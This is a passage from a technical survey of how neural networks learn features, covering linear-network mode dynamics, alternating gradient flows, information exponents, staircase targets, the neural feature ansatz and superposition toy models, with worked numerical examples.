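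A more recent work has a title that promises a firmer answer. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that linearisation doesn't always describe fine-tuning, and they add a penalty that makes it do so. The penalty is (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. With a squared-error loss, and provided the network is smooth enough near those values, they prove that

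‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ C (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where C depends on the pretrained model's error and on how steeply its output changes with the weights. Without the penalty, the corresponding limit is Ct, which grows for as long as training continues. At t = 100, that limit is 100C, while a penalty with λ = 0.1 holds it to about 10C.

They also bound the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linearisation. That bound still grows with training time, so it guarantees little about a long training run. Too strong a penalty can also hurt performance by preventing changes the task requires.

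The theorem shows how to make fine-tuning lazy, but not that it is normally lazy. Simon and colleagues think the evidence suggests that language models fine-tune in a nearly linearised regime. That seems fair for short training on tasks that resemble pretraining. But RoBERTa-base is very small by current standards, and experiments with a few dozen examples per task tell us little about the long fine-tuning runs companies now do, often with reinforcement learning.

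### Which features a linear network learns first

Rich training is harder to analyse because the kernel changes along with the weights. The standard solvable case is a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no ReLU or other nonlinearity. With two layers, its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the extra layer changes how the network learns because the output depends on products of weights.

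Suppose the network has two inputs and two outputs, and the correct answers are

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂) and y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂

So the task splits into two independent parts, called modes. One links the sum of the inputs to the sum of the outputs with strength 3, and the other links the differences with strength 1. Singular value decomposition finds such modes in any matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and their strengths are the matrix's singular values.

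Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how quickly a linear network learns each mode. Their solution needs several assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- The starting weights are aligned with the modes. Each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the directions that other modes use.
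- The weights are balanced. For each mode, the weight w into the hidden direction equals the weight a out of it.
- The starting weights are small.

Under these assumptions the modes don't affect one another, and each behaves like a network with two weights. If the mode has strength s, its share of the loss is ½(s − aw)², and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = a(s − aw) and da/dt = w(s − aw)

Let u = aw be the strength that the network has learned so far. By the product rule,

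du/dt = a(dw/dt) + w(da/dt) = (a² + w²)(s − u)

Balanced weights stay balanced, so a² = w² = u, and the equation becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for logistic growth. The mode grows slowly while u is near zero, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. It then speeds up, and finally levels off as u approaches s. Solving for the time at which the mode reaches half its full strength gives

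t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

where u₀ is the starting value of u. With u₀ = 0.001, the mode of strength 3 gets halfway at t = ln(2999)/6, or about 1.33. The mode of strength 1 gets halfway at t = ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one is only at 1.4 percent of its final strength.

Between these times, the network has learned the sum but not the difference. Both of its outputs are close to 1.5(x₁ + x₂). If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, its outputs are roughly (1.5, 1.5) instead of the correct (2, 1). The network treats the two inputs as interchangeable until a hidden feature that distinguishes them arises.

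Would a network with a single layer of weights learn in the same order? For whitened inputs, its modes follow du/dt = s − u. Every mode that starts at zero then gets halfway at t = ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever its strength, so no mode comes first. The order in the two-layer network comes from the factor a² + w², which is the tangent kernel of the two-weight network without its scale factor. In lazy training that factor stays nearly constant. Here it starts close to zero and grows with the mode itself, so a mode with a head start pulls further ahead. (A fixed kernel can also fit some patterns faster than others, but the starting weights and the inputs alone set those speeds.)

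The result gives a more precise explanation of why a broad feature might arise before a narrow one. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches shared more properties. The strongest modes in such data correspond to the broadest divisions of the tree. A network therefore learns broad distinctions before finer ones, much as "vehicle" might come before "sports car". Earlier work had found that the same learning process reproduces some aspects of how infants learn to distinguish broad categories before narrow ones.

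They trained these networks from small random weights that were not aligned with the modes, so the modes had to compete for hidden directions. The exact solution still matched the learning curves reasonably well, though the networks learned somewhat later than predicted. It also matched a network with a tanh nonlinearity, but they warn that this probably depends on the task.

The theory also predicts which features never arise. If the hidden layer has too few neurons to represent every mode, the trained network represents only the strongest modes. With one hidden neuron, the network in the example would learn the sum but not the difference. But the theory does not assign each feature to a particular neuron. The hidden direction that represents the sum depends on the starting weights and may be spread over many neurons.

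### Plateaus and jumps

In the example, the strong mode takes 0.73 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its full strength, whatever the starting weights. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait between one mode and the next. With u₀ = 0.001, the two modes reach half strength 2.12 units apart. With u₀ = 0.000001, they reach it at about 2.49 and 6.91, 4.42 units apart. As the starting weights shrink, the rises take up less of the total time, and the loss curve looks more like a staircase.

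Each flat stretch of the staircase lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. If we write the two learned strengths as a pair, the loss at (0, 0) is ½(3² + 1²) = 5, and the gradient is zero because every weight is zero. At (3, 0) the loss is 0.5, and the gradient is zero because the first mode has no error left and the weights of the second are still zero. At (3, 1) the loss is zero and training is finished. A run that starts with weights close to zero stays near (0, 0) for a long time, moves quickly to (3, 0), stays near there for a while, and then moves to (3, 1). Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

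A linear network of this kind has saddles but no bad local minima, so training can slow for a long time without getting stuck permanently. During a plateau, the loss is almost constant, but the weak mode may be growing exponentially from a tiny value, so a flat loss is poor evidence that no feature is forming.

Simon and colleagues list three things besides small starting weights that strengthen this tendency to learn one component at a time: greater depth, more noise from training on small batches, and a penalty on large weights.

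### Alternating Gradient Flows

The linear solution describes modes rather than neurons and doesn't cover nonlinear networks. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) propose a more general description of what happens between jumps in networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights.

They divide the hidden neurons into active ones, which contribute to the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to matter. The active neurons leave some error, r(x) = y(x) − f(x), where y(x) is the right answer and f(x) is what the active neurons produce. Each dormant neuron then has a utility, which is the average over the data of

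(the neuron's own output on x) · r(x)

calculated with the neuron's weights rescaled to length 1. The utility is high if the neuron, once it grew, would correct errors that the active neurons still make.

Two things happen to a dormant neuron. Its weights rotate towards a direction of higher utility, and they grow in length. At small sizes the rotation is much faster, so a neuron has usually found a useful direction long before it affects the output. For common kinds of neuron, its length grows exponentially at a rate of twice its utility:

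d(ln‖θᵢ‖)/dt = 2ηUᵢ

Dormant neurons are too small to influence each other, so they compete only in a race to accumulate enough utility to reach a length of about 1. Which neuron gets there first depends on how useful each neuron's direction is, how long the neuron took to find that direction and how large it was at the start.

For the two modes above, with u₀ = 0.001, each mode's pair of weights starts with a length of about 0.045, so it must grow by a factor of about 22, and ln 22 is roughly 3.1. An aligned mode of strength s has a utility of s/2, so it grows at rate s (with η = 1). The strong mode therefore becomes active at about 3.1/3, or 1.04, and the weak one at about 3.1. As expected, these times are a little earlier than the exact half-strength times of 1.33 and 3.45.

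After a neuron becomes active, all the active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This leaves a new error, which changes the utility of every dormant neuron. If the newly active neuron has removed the part of the error in its direction, a dormant neuron that had been turning towards the same direction may have to rotate towards a more useful one. The dormant neurons then continue increasing their utility until another becomes active. The method is named for this alternation between dormant neurons increasing their utility and active neurons reducing the loss.

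The strength of the evidence varies with the type of network. For diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is the product of its own two weights, Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero. For the fully connected linear networks that Saxe studied, they offer a conjecture that fits their simulations. They also recover an earlier result about transformers that have attention but no nonlinearity. When such a transformer is trained to do linear regression on examples in its prompt, its attention heads learn the directions in which the inputs vary most, starting with the one with the largest variance. The same approach predicts the order in which frequencies appear when a network learns modular addition.

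The framework comes closer than the linear theory to explaining why a particular neuron acquires a particular feature. Under this framework, the neuron's starting direction, its starting size and the errors left by other neurons together determine which feature it acquires. The framework also explains how the same features could arise in the same order in two training runs but in different neurons.

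### Where the assumptions fail

Real networks rarely start with weights close to zero. Kunin et al. treat the scale of the initial weights as an adjustable parameter. Very large values give lazy training, a middle setting corresponds to the maximal update parameterization, and only very small values produce clean jumps between saddles. At the middle setting, hidden features do change, but several can grow at once instead of one after another from strongest to weakest.

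They acknowledge that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps. Drawing on research on scaling laws, they suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps. This could be true, but the loss curve can't confirm it, because a gradual process would look the same. To test it, researchers would have to follow individual features through training and see whether each one rises abruptly.

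Whitened inputs are just as unrealistic. Without whitening, a mode starts to grow earlier when its input varies more, as well as when the right answer depends on it more strongly. Suppose the answer is the sum of two uncorrelated inputs, the first with variance 9 and weight 1, and the second with variance 1 and weight 2. Their correlations with the answer are 9 and 2, so the network learns the first input earlier, even though the answer is more sensitive to the second. A common but unimportant pattern can therefore arise before a rare and important one.

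The optimiser can matter even more. Both theories assume gradient flow on a squared error, but engineers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. As Malladi and colleagues explain, Adam with a small learning rate behaves early in training as if it used only the sign of each gradient. Suppose each mode has its own pair of weights, and every weight grows at a speed of 1 until its mode is complete. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the mode of strength 3 gets halfway when its weights reach √1.5, at t of about 1.19. The mode of strength 1 gets halfway when its weights reach √0.5, at about 0.68, so the weaker mode now comes first. This case is idealised, and Adam's later behaviour is more complicated, but it shows that strong patterns don't come first under every learning rule.

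A more basic problem for the account of dormant neurons is that it covers only two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer. Kunin and colleagues name this restriction as the main limitation of their work. In such a network, neurons affect each other's training only through the error that remains. In a deeper network, a neuron's usefulness also depends on the neurons below and above it. The car detector's usefulness, for example, depends on wheel detectors and on later layers that use information about cars.

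Finally, every hidden feature in a linear network is a weighted sum of the inputs, and no weighted sum of pixels is a good wheel detector. The linear theory also can't explain how networks learn some targets. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 at random and the right answer is their product, neither input correlates with the answer. Every mode then has strength s = 0, and the equation du/dt = 2u(s − u) predicts that the network learns nothing. A nonlinear network can learn the product, but gradient descent has to get its initial direction from something other than a linear correlation.

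## How does gradient descent find the direction of a feature?

Before training, a neuron's weights point in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the useful one, so gradient descent has only a faint signal to follow. The signal is clearest when the useful direction correlates linearly with the right answer. It is weaker when the answer depends on the product of two inputs, which a linear network can't learn, but a nonlinear network can still use it.

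### A neuron and one hidden direction

Theorists study this search with a single-index model, a target that depends on the input only through one hidden direction. The input x has d coordinates, each an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is y = g(z), where z = v·x, the hidden direction v is a vector of length 1, and g is a function of one variable.

Suppose a neuron's weight vector w also has length 1. Its overlap with the hidden direction is m = w·v, which is 1 if the neuron points along v and 0 if it is perpendicular. The squares of the neuron's overlaps with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random neuron typically starts with m around 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000.

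The gradient depends on how the neuron's output correlates with y, and Hermite polynomials make this easy to calculate. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Apart from a constant, we can write any reasonable function of a Gaussian variable as a weighted sum of them. Polynomials of different orders don't correlate with each other, and the k-th polynomials of w·x and z have an average product of k!·mᵏ. The average product of the neuron's output and the answer is therefore, up to a constant,

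c₁g₁m + 2c₂g₂m² + 6c₃g₃m³ + …

where cₖ and gₖ are the weights of the k-th polynomial in the neuron's activation function and in the target. When m is tiny, the first nonzero term dominates. Its order, k, is the information exponent.

Gradient descent follows the slope of this expression, and the slope of mᵏ is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. If we drop the constants and assume that the sign is favourable, the early growth of the overlap is

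dm/dt = mᵏ⁻¹

With d = 10,000, the time needed to get from m = 0.01 to m = 0.5 is:

- for k = 1, 0.5 − 0.01, or about 0.5
- for k = 2, ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9
- for k = 3, 1/0.01 − 1/0.5, or 98

When k = 3, the overlap takes 50 units of time to double from 0.01 to 0.02, but only 8 to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying d by 100 leaves the total time to reach 0.5 almost unchanged when k = 1, but raises it to 6.2 when k = 2 and to 998 when k = 3.

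The exponent k can differ from the target's degree. The target z³ is cubic, but it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it contains a linear term and has k = 1. Subtracting 3z removes that term and makes the search about 200 times longer.

### How many examples the search takes

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2021) introduced the information exponent and worked out how many examples the search needs under online stochastic gradient descent, which takes one step on each example and never uses it again. Apart from some logarithmic factors, the search needs on the order of d examples when k = 1, d log d when k = 2, and dᵏ⁻¹ when k is 3 or more. With d = 10,000 and k = 3, that is about 100 million examples.

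The number is so large because the gradient from one example is mostly noise. Suppose k = 3 and each step has size s. The useful part of the gradient raises m by about s·m² per step. The noise is about √d long and pushes the neuron sideways. Rescaling the weights to length 1 then shrinks m by about s²dm/2. The gain exceeds the loss only if s is below 2m/d, which is 0.000002 at the start. With steps of a millionth of a time unit, 98 time units take 98 million examples, close to the theoretical d².

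Except when k = 1, this initial search uses nearly all the data, and the neuron improves quickly once it has a substantial overlap. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues found that larger batches, up to about d^(k/2) examples, reduce the number of steps without changing the total number of examples. In the k = 3 case, a batch could contain a million examples, and training would take about 100 steps.

These figures are discouraging, but Ben Arous and colleagues note that many familiar problems have an exponent of 1 or 2, including learning a target made from a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron.

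### Faster ways to find the direction

The dᵏ⁻¹ requirement applies to online gradient descent, and other algorithms can need far fewer examples. For y = z³ − 3z, y is above 2 only when z is above 2, so we can estimate v by averaging the inputs of all the examples whose answers exceed 2. With 100,000 examples, about 2,275 qualify. Their average has a component of about 2.4 along v and noise with a total length of about 2.1 in the other directions, so its overlap with v is about 0.75. This method uses a thousandth of the examples that online gradient descent would need.

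The trick works because replacing y by "is y above 2?" creates a linear correlation that y itself lacks. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent we can get by transforming the answers, and for this target it is 1. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the generative exponent k* is above 2, two broad classes of efficient algorithm need at least on the order of d^(k*/2) examples, although about d examples contain enough information to identify the direction. The paper also constructs smooth targets with arbitrarily large k*, so the difficulty of finding some directions has little to do with gradient descent.

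Ordinary gradient descent can get some of the benefit of transformed answers by reusing examples. The first step on an example adds a multiple of yx to the neuron's weights. This shifts the neuron's input on that example by an amount proportional to y, because x·x is about d. A fresh example would have no such shift. On the second step with the same example, the slope of the activation function depends on the shift, so the example's contribution to the gradient is x multiplied by a nonlinear function of y.

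Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describe earlier proofs that standard two-layer networks can find the relevant directions with roughly d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when the generative exponent is at most 2. These proofs are much closer to how people train networks than the online theory is, but they don't cover every case of practical interest. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that very noisy answers can make the search require much more computation, even for these apparently favourable targets.

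"Roughly d" also leaves out constants that matter in practice. Montanari and Wang calculated them for the target z², using a single neuron with a smooth activation function. The best known efficient method needs more than 0.5 examples per input dimension (n/d > 0.5). It builds a matrix from the inputs, weighted by a function of their answers, and uses the matrix's leading eigenvector as its estimate of the direction. Gradient descent from random weights needed about 6 examples per dimension, which matched the theory's prediction. Starting from the eigenvector estimate instead, it needed about a fifth as many.

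The calculation also suggests how the neuron turns from its random starting direction towards v. The gradient first moves it in directions that help it fit the training examples but have nothing to do with v. With enough examples, the loss surface then curves downwards along a direction that overlaps with v, and the neuron speeds up along it. In a run with d = 5,000 and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss hardly changed. Later, the neuron turned towards v and the gap between the two losses closed. This is a simple case of grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has begun to fit its training data. Montanari and Wang prove when the downward curvature appears, but they support the claim that it drives the later learning only with a heuristic argument and simulations.

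### One large step

What does a single gradient step do to a whole layer of neurons? Suppose the network's output starts near zero, so that its error on each example is simply y. For a neuron with a small weight vector w and a smooth activation function, a step of size η changes the weights by approximately

Δw = η(c₀q + c₁Cw)

where q is the average of yx, C is the average of the matrix yxxᵀ, and c₀ and c₁ depend on the neuron's output weight and activation function.

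If y = z, then q = v and C = 0, so the step pushes every neuron along the hidden direction v. The layer's weight matrix becomes its random starting matrix plus a rank-one matrix. If the step is small, the rank-one matrix is too weak to matter. But if η and the constants are 1, a neuron of length 1 with overlap m = 0.01 gets new weights w + v, and its overlap rises to 0.71.

If y = z² − 1, then q = 0 and Cw = 2mv. The push still points along v, but its size depends on m, the neuron's accidental overlap with v, so it is only 0.02. Reaching 0.71 would take a step 50 times larger. For z³ − 3z, both terms vanish and the remaining push is proportional to m², so the step would have to be thousands of times larger.

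In 2022, Jimmy Ba, Alex Damian and their respective colleagues analysed networks that take a large gradient step on the first layer before fitting the output weights. Simon and colleagues count both studies among the proofs that networks can outperform kernel methods with fewer examples by learning relevant features. The Damian group's guarantee for polynomials requires every hidden direction to show up in second-order correlations. Kumar (2026) points out in *Awakening of the Buddha* that this excludes targets such as z³ − 3z.

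One large step is easier to analyse than a long run, but it can require a very large number of examples. For z² − 1 and d = 10,000, averaging over 100 million examples still leaves noise of about 0.014 in Cw, against a signal of 0.02. Many small steps need far fewer examples because each increase in m strengthens the next update.

### How one learned feature helps the next

A multi-index model has several hidden directions, and gradient descent may find some of them much more easily than others. Montanari and Wang give the example of a generic target that depends on z₁ and z₂ and doesn't change when we swap them. The target's value can show that z₁ + z₂ is large, but not which of the two is larger. Gradient descent finds the direction of the sum within a few steps, while all the neurons stay almost perpendicular to the direction of the difference for much longer.

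A feature the network has already learned can also make another easier to find. Suppose the target is the product z₁z₂z₃, and a neuron's overlaps with the three directions, m₁, m₂ and m₃, are each 0.01. The gradient along the third direction is proportional to m₁m₂, which is 0.0001. All three overlaps grow according to dm/dt = m² and reach 0.5 after 98 time units.

Now suppose the target is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. The first term raises m₁ to 0.5 in about 0.5 time units. The second term pushes m₂ at a speed of m₁, now 0.5, so m₂ takes about one more unit. The third pushes m₃ at a speed of m₁m₂, or 0.25, so m₃ takes about two more. The total is roughly 3.4 units, even though this target includes the harder one. Without the middle term, m₂ and m₃ have to grow together from 0.01, and the total rises to about 8.3.

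Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues named this the staircase property. Each new term adds one direction to those that earlier terms have revealed. In 2022, they presented a broader version as a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for two-layer networks to learn certain targets by stochastic gradient descent.

The staircase is a clear case of interaction taking part in formation. The second feature forms quickly because the network multiplies it by the first on the way to the output. If we removed the first feature partway through training, the second would lose most of its gradient. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, describe the same effect with a handful of variables. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, their loss is

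L = ½(1 − p₁b₁a₁)² + ½(1 − p₂b₂a₁a₂)²

Here a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the first layer passes on each input, b₁ and b₂ are the output weights for the two terms, and p₁ and p₂ are constants set by the data and the activation function. Gradient flow gives

da₂/dt = (1 − p₂b₂a₁a₂) p₂b₂a₁

so the growth of a₂ is proportional to a₁. When they trained real two-layer networks on staircase targets with up to three terms, the loss fell in as many steps as there were terms, at roughly the predicted times. They admit that the agreement surprised them, because they did not derive the equations rigorously from the network. The equations also treat all neurons alike, and their predictions get worse on targets where different neurons need to specialise.

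Features such as a wheel detector must be built from other features, and depth allows a network to do this. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio et al., 2026) applies the formula for Δw to each layer in turn, replacing x with the activations of the layer below. Small steps repeatedly multiply a neuron's weights by C, so the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude come to dominate. The next layer then detects correlations among the resulting features.

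Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The first layer can find the two pairs from second-order correlations. Once the network represents them as p = x₁x₂ and r = x₃x₄, the last term is pr, which the network can find from a second-order correlation between hidden features instead of a fourth-order one between inputs. But if the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, the pairs have no second-order correlation with the answer, so the first layer gets no signal to build them. Learning in steps therefore requires a target whose simple parts each correlate with the answer in a way the current layer can detect.

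Dandi and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that doesn't use backpropagation. When data and training steps were scarce, it matched or beat networks trained one layer at a time by gradient descent at separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. However, their derivation assumes tiny starting weights and layer-by-layer training, and they present its relevance to ordinary deep networks as a hypothesis.

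### The neural feature ansatz

All these calculations need a known target. In 2024, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a relation that researchers can check in any trained network, without knowing the hidden directions. It uses the gradient of the network's output f with respect to its input, ∇f, which shows which changes to the input would alter the output most. Averaging the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ over the data gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. The neural feature ansatz is the claim that

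W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ AGOP^α

where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and α is a positive power, often ½. The left side measures how strongly the first layer responds to each direction in the input, and the right side measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. According to the ansatz, the layer amplifies the directions that matter most to the output.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that in a linear network with L layers and balanced weights, W₁ᵀW₁ stays proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP) raised to the power α = 1/L throughout training. For example, suppose a network with one weight per layer outputs 4x. Its gradient is 4, so the AGOP is 4² = 16. With two layers, each weight is 2, and W₁ᵀW₁ is 4, the square root of 16. With three layers, each weight is about 1.59, and W₁ᵀW₁ is about 2.52, the cube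 root of 16.

Radhakrishnan's group also turned the ansatz into a learning algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine, which has no neurons:

1. Fit a kernel method to the training data. Such a method predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs.
2. Calculate the predictor's AGOP.
3. Stretch the inputs along the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive, and shrink the others.
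4. Fit the kernel method again to the transformed inputs, and repeat.

Even if the first predictor is only slightly more sensitive to a relevant direction than to the rest, stretching that direction makes the next predictor more sensitive to it. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports that this algorithm averaged 85.1 percent accuracy over 120 small tabular datasets, compared with 83.7 percent for the same kind of kernel without feature learning. Given 50,000 examples, the algorithm also identified which 4 of 50 inputs determined the sign of a product, and it can grok modular arithmetic. Evidently, processes other than gradient descent on neurons can learn such features.

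But the ansatz fails for some very simple networks. Tansley and colleagues consider

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. A network with two hidden neurons can represent this exactly, with one neuron for each input. W₁ᵀW₁ is then the identity matrix, which treats all directions equally. Each input affects the output half the time, and both do a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ off it. Its eigenvalues are ¾ for the sum of the inputs and ¼ for their difference, and no positive power makes them equal. The researchers add that a wider network could satisfy the ansatz by including neurons whose output weights are zero. Such neurons change W₁ᵀW₁ without changing what the network computes, so the function alone can't settle whether the relation holds.

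Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a more extreme example of this failure. Their target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the input is (1, 1, 0, 0) in all but about one in 100,000 examples. The AGOP averages over the data, so it almost entirely reflects x₁ and x₂. But the network needs much larger weights for x₃ and x₄, because their product has a coefficient 50 times as large. After training, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and W₁ᵀW₁ was below 0.07.

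They propose an alternative that they can derive. Suppose training includes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² on a layer's weights. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero, so λW = −∂L/∂W, where L is the loss without the penalty. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ₕℓ)hᵀ

where h is the layer's input and ∇ₕℓ is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to h. They call this the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT. On the target that defeated the ansatz, its cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994. It also correlated better with the weights in most layers of five-layer networks trained on images.

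FACT is a firmer result than the ansatz, but it is limited as an account of how features form. It describes the balance between the remaining errors and the weight penalty at the end of training, not how training reached that balance. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the plain FACT matrix correlated poorly with the weights for most of training and matched them only near the end. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which seems reasonable if the counterexamples are treated as limits on where the law applies.

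### Hidden progress and feature unlearning

The AGOP is useful even where the ansatz fails, because its leading eigenvectors show which directions the network currently uses. Kumar used it to follow two-layer ReLU networks during a plateau in the loss. One target was x₂ multiplied by a smooth version of ReLU(x₁), so the network had to find the plane spanned by two hidden directions. By step 200, the alignment between this plane and the AGOP's two leading directions had risen from 0.028 to 0.986 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the loss had barely changed from its initial value of about 1.

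The new features were already useful by step 200. When Kumar kept the hidden neurons fixed and fitted new output weights, the error was 0.455, compared with 0.829 at the start. The network's own output had not improved because its weights were still too small. The network had found the right plane, but many neurons pointed between the two hidden directions, so it did not have one neuron for x₁ and another for x₂. Kumar also proves that features can form during a plateau, but the proof covers a different family of targets and assumes exact averages over all possible inputs and sometimes extremely small starting weights.

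Training can also undo a feature. Andrea Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani described this feature unlearning under gradient flow in 2025. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the analysis to stochastic gradient descent in an infinitely wide two-layer network. It reduces training to two variables, the overlap m that all neurons share and their common output weight a.

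A small example shows how unlearning can happen. Let each neuron compute s + (s² − 1) from its input s, and let the target be z − 0.1(z² − 1). The parts of the neurons' weights that are perpendicular to v are random and average out, so the network's output is

amz + am²(z² − 1)

A perfect fit would need am = 1 and am² = −0.1, but am² can't be negative while a is positive. With a starting at 1 and the overlap m at 0, the linear term first pulls the neurons towards v. Solving Imai and colleagues' equations for this case shows that m rises to about 0.42 as the loss falls from 0.51 to about 0.23. Then a slowly grows and m shrinks back towards zero. This keeps am close to 1 while removing the unwanted quadratic term, so the loss keeps falling towards 0.01.

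Imai and colleagues conclude that the target's main nonlinear term drives unlearning, and that larger initial output weights reduce it. Their equations assume infinite width and fresh data at every step. A finite network could not represent v through ever weaker overlaps indefinitely, so the effect may be milder in practice. Where it does occur, someone who examined only the final weights would find neurons pointing in nearly random directions and could wrongly conclude that training had been lazy from the start.

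## Why do learned features have the geometry they have?

A target such as z₁ + z₁z₂ determines the directions a network has to find. A language model's training text doesn't assign a direction to "January" or an angle between "January" and "February", yet the vectors for the months in trained models form a ring. The geometry of a set of features is their lengths and the angles between them. Their directions are often arbitrary, because rotating a representation and adjusting the weights applied to it leaves every output the same. Researchers have traced the angles to a shortage of dimensions, chance differences in the starting weights, and patterns in the training data.

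### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a very small network whose features have to share space. Its input x is a list of n features, most of them zero at any one time. The network compresses them into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer, so the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between feature directions. The loss is the squared error, and the experimenter can weight errors on some features more than others.

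Suppose a network has one hidden dimension and two equally important features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network could store them in opposite directions, with weights W = (1, −1) and bias b = 0. Its outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are correct unless both features are active. When both are active, they cancel, so both outputs are 0 and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p².

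The network could instead store the first feature perfectly and always output the mean, p, for the second. The expected error is then the variance of the second feature, p(1 − p).

Storing two features in opposite directions gives a lower error than storing only one when 2p² < p(1 − p), which means p < 1/3. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.0099, so superposition reduces the error by a factor of about 50. Superposition works here because the ReLU turns the false reading of −1 for the absent feature into 0. Without the ReLU, opposite directions would give an error of 2p(1 − p) even with the best biases, twice the error of storing one feature.

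The threshold of 1/3 applies when the biases for opposite directions are zero. A small positive bias reduces the error when both features are active but increases it on all other inputs. If the weights stay at 1 and −1, the best bias lowers the error at p = 1/3 from 0.222 to 0.190, and opposite directions then give the lower error at any p below about 0.38. For rare features, the bias makes almost no difference.

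Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice by training ten networks at each of many settings. They varied how often features were active and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Their phase diagram has three regions, where the network stores only the first feature, stores both in opposite directions, or stores only the second. The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement switches where two error curves cross, even though each arrangement's error changes smoothly. With zero biases for the opposite arrangement, the calculation above puts the threshold at p = 1/12 when the second feature is a tenth as important, because losing the first feature when the two cancel then adds much more error than leaving out the second.

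### Polygons and jumps

With more features and dimensions, the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's vector and Ŵᵢ is the same vector rescaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions, including 2/5 for each of five features in a pentagon, 2/3 for three in a triangle, and 3/4 for four in a tetrahedron. These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel each other spread out on a sphere.

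Correlations between features distort the pattern. When features tend to occur together, the network places them at right angles if it has room. With less room it places them side by side, and with still less it stores only their sum. Features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions, where they interfere least. A language model's features differ in frequency and importance and are often correlated, so we shouldn't expect perfect pentagons there. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model.

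The geometry also changes in jumps. In one run, all the features ended up in opposite pairs, but during training the scores of some of them jumped between values and swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. Another run had two sets of three correlated features and three hidden dimensions. Early on, the network learned roughly what a linear network would learn. It went through several distinct stages, each a simple geometric rearrangement, before the six features formed an octahedron.

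### What training reaches

The phase diagram compares finished arrangements, but gradient descent has to get to one. In the network with two features and one dimension, the signs of the starting weights can determine whether it gets to the best one. Suppose the features are so rare that we can ignore inputs with both active, and hold the biases at zero. If the weights w₁ and w₂ start with opposite signs, the ReLU removes all the interference and, apart from a constant factor, each weight grows on its own:

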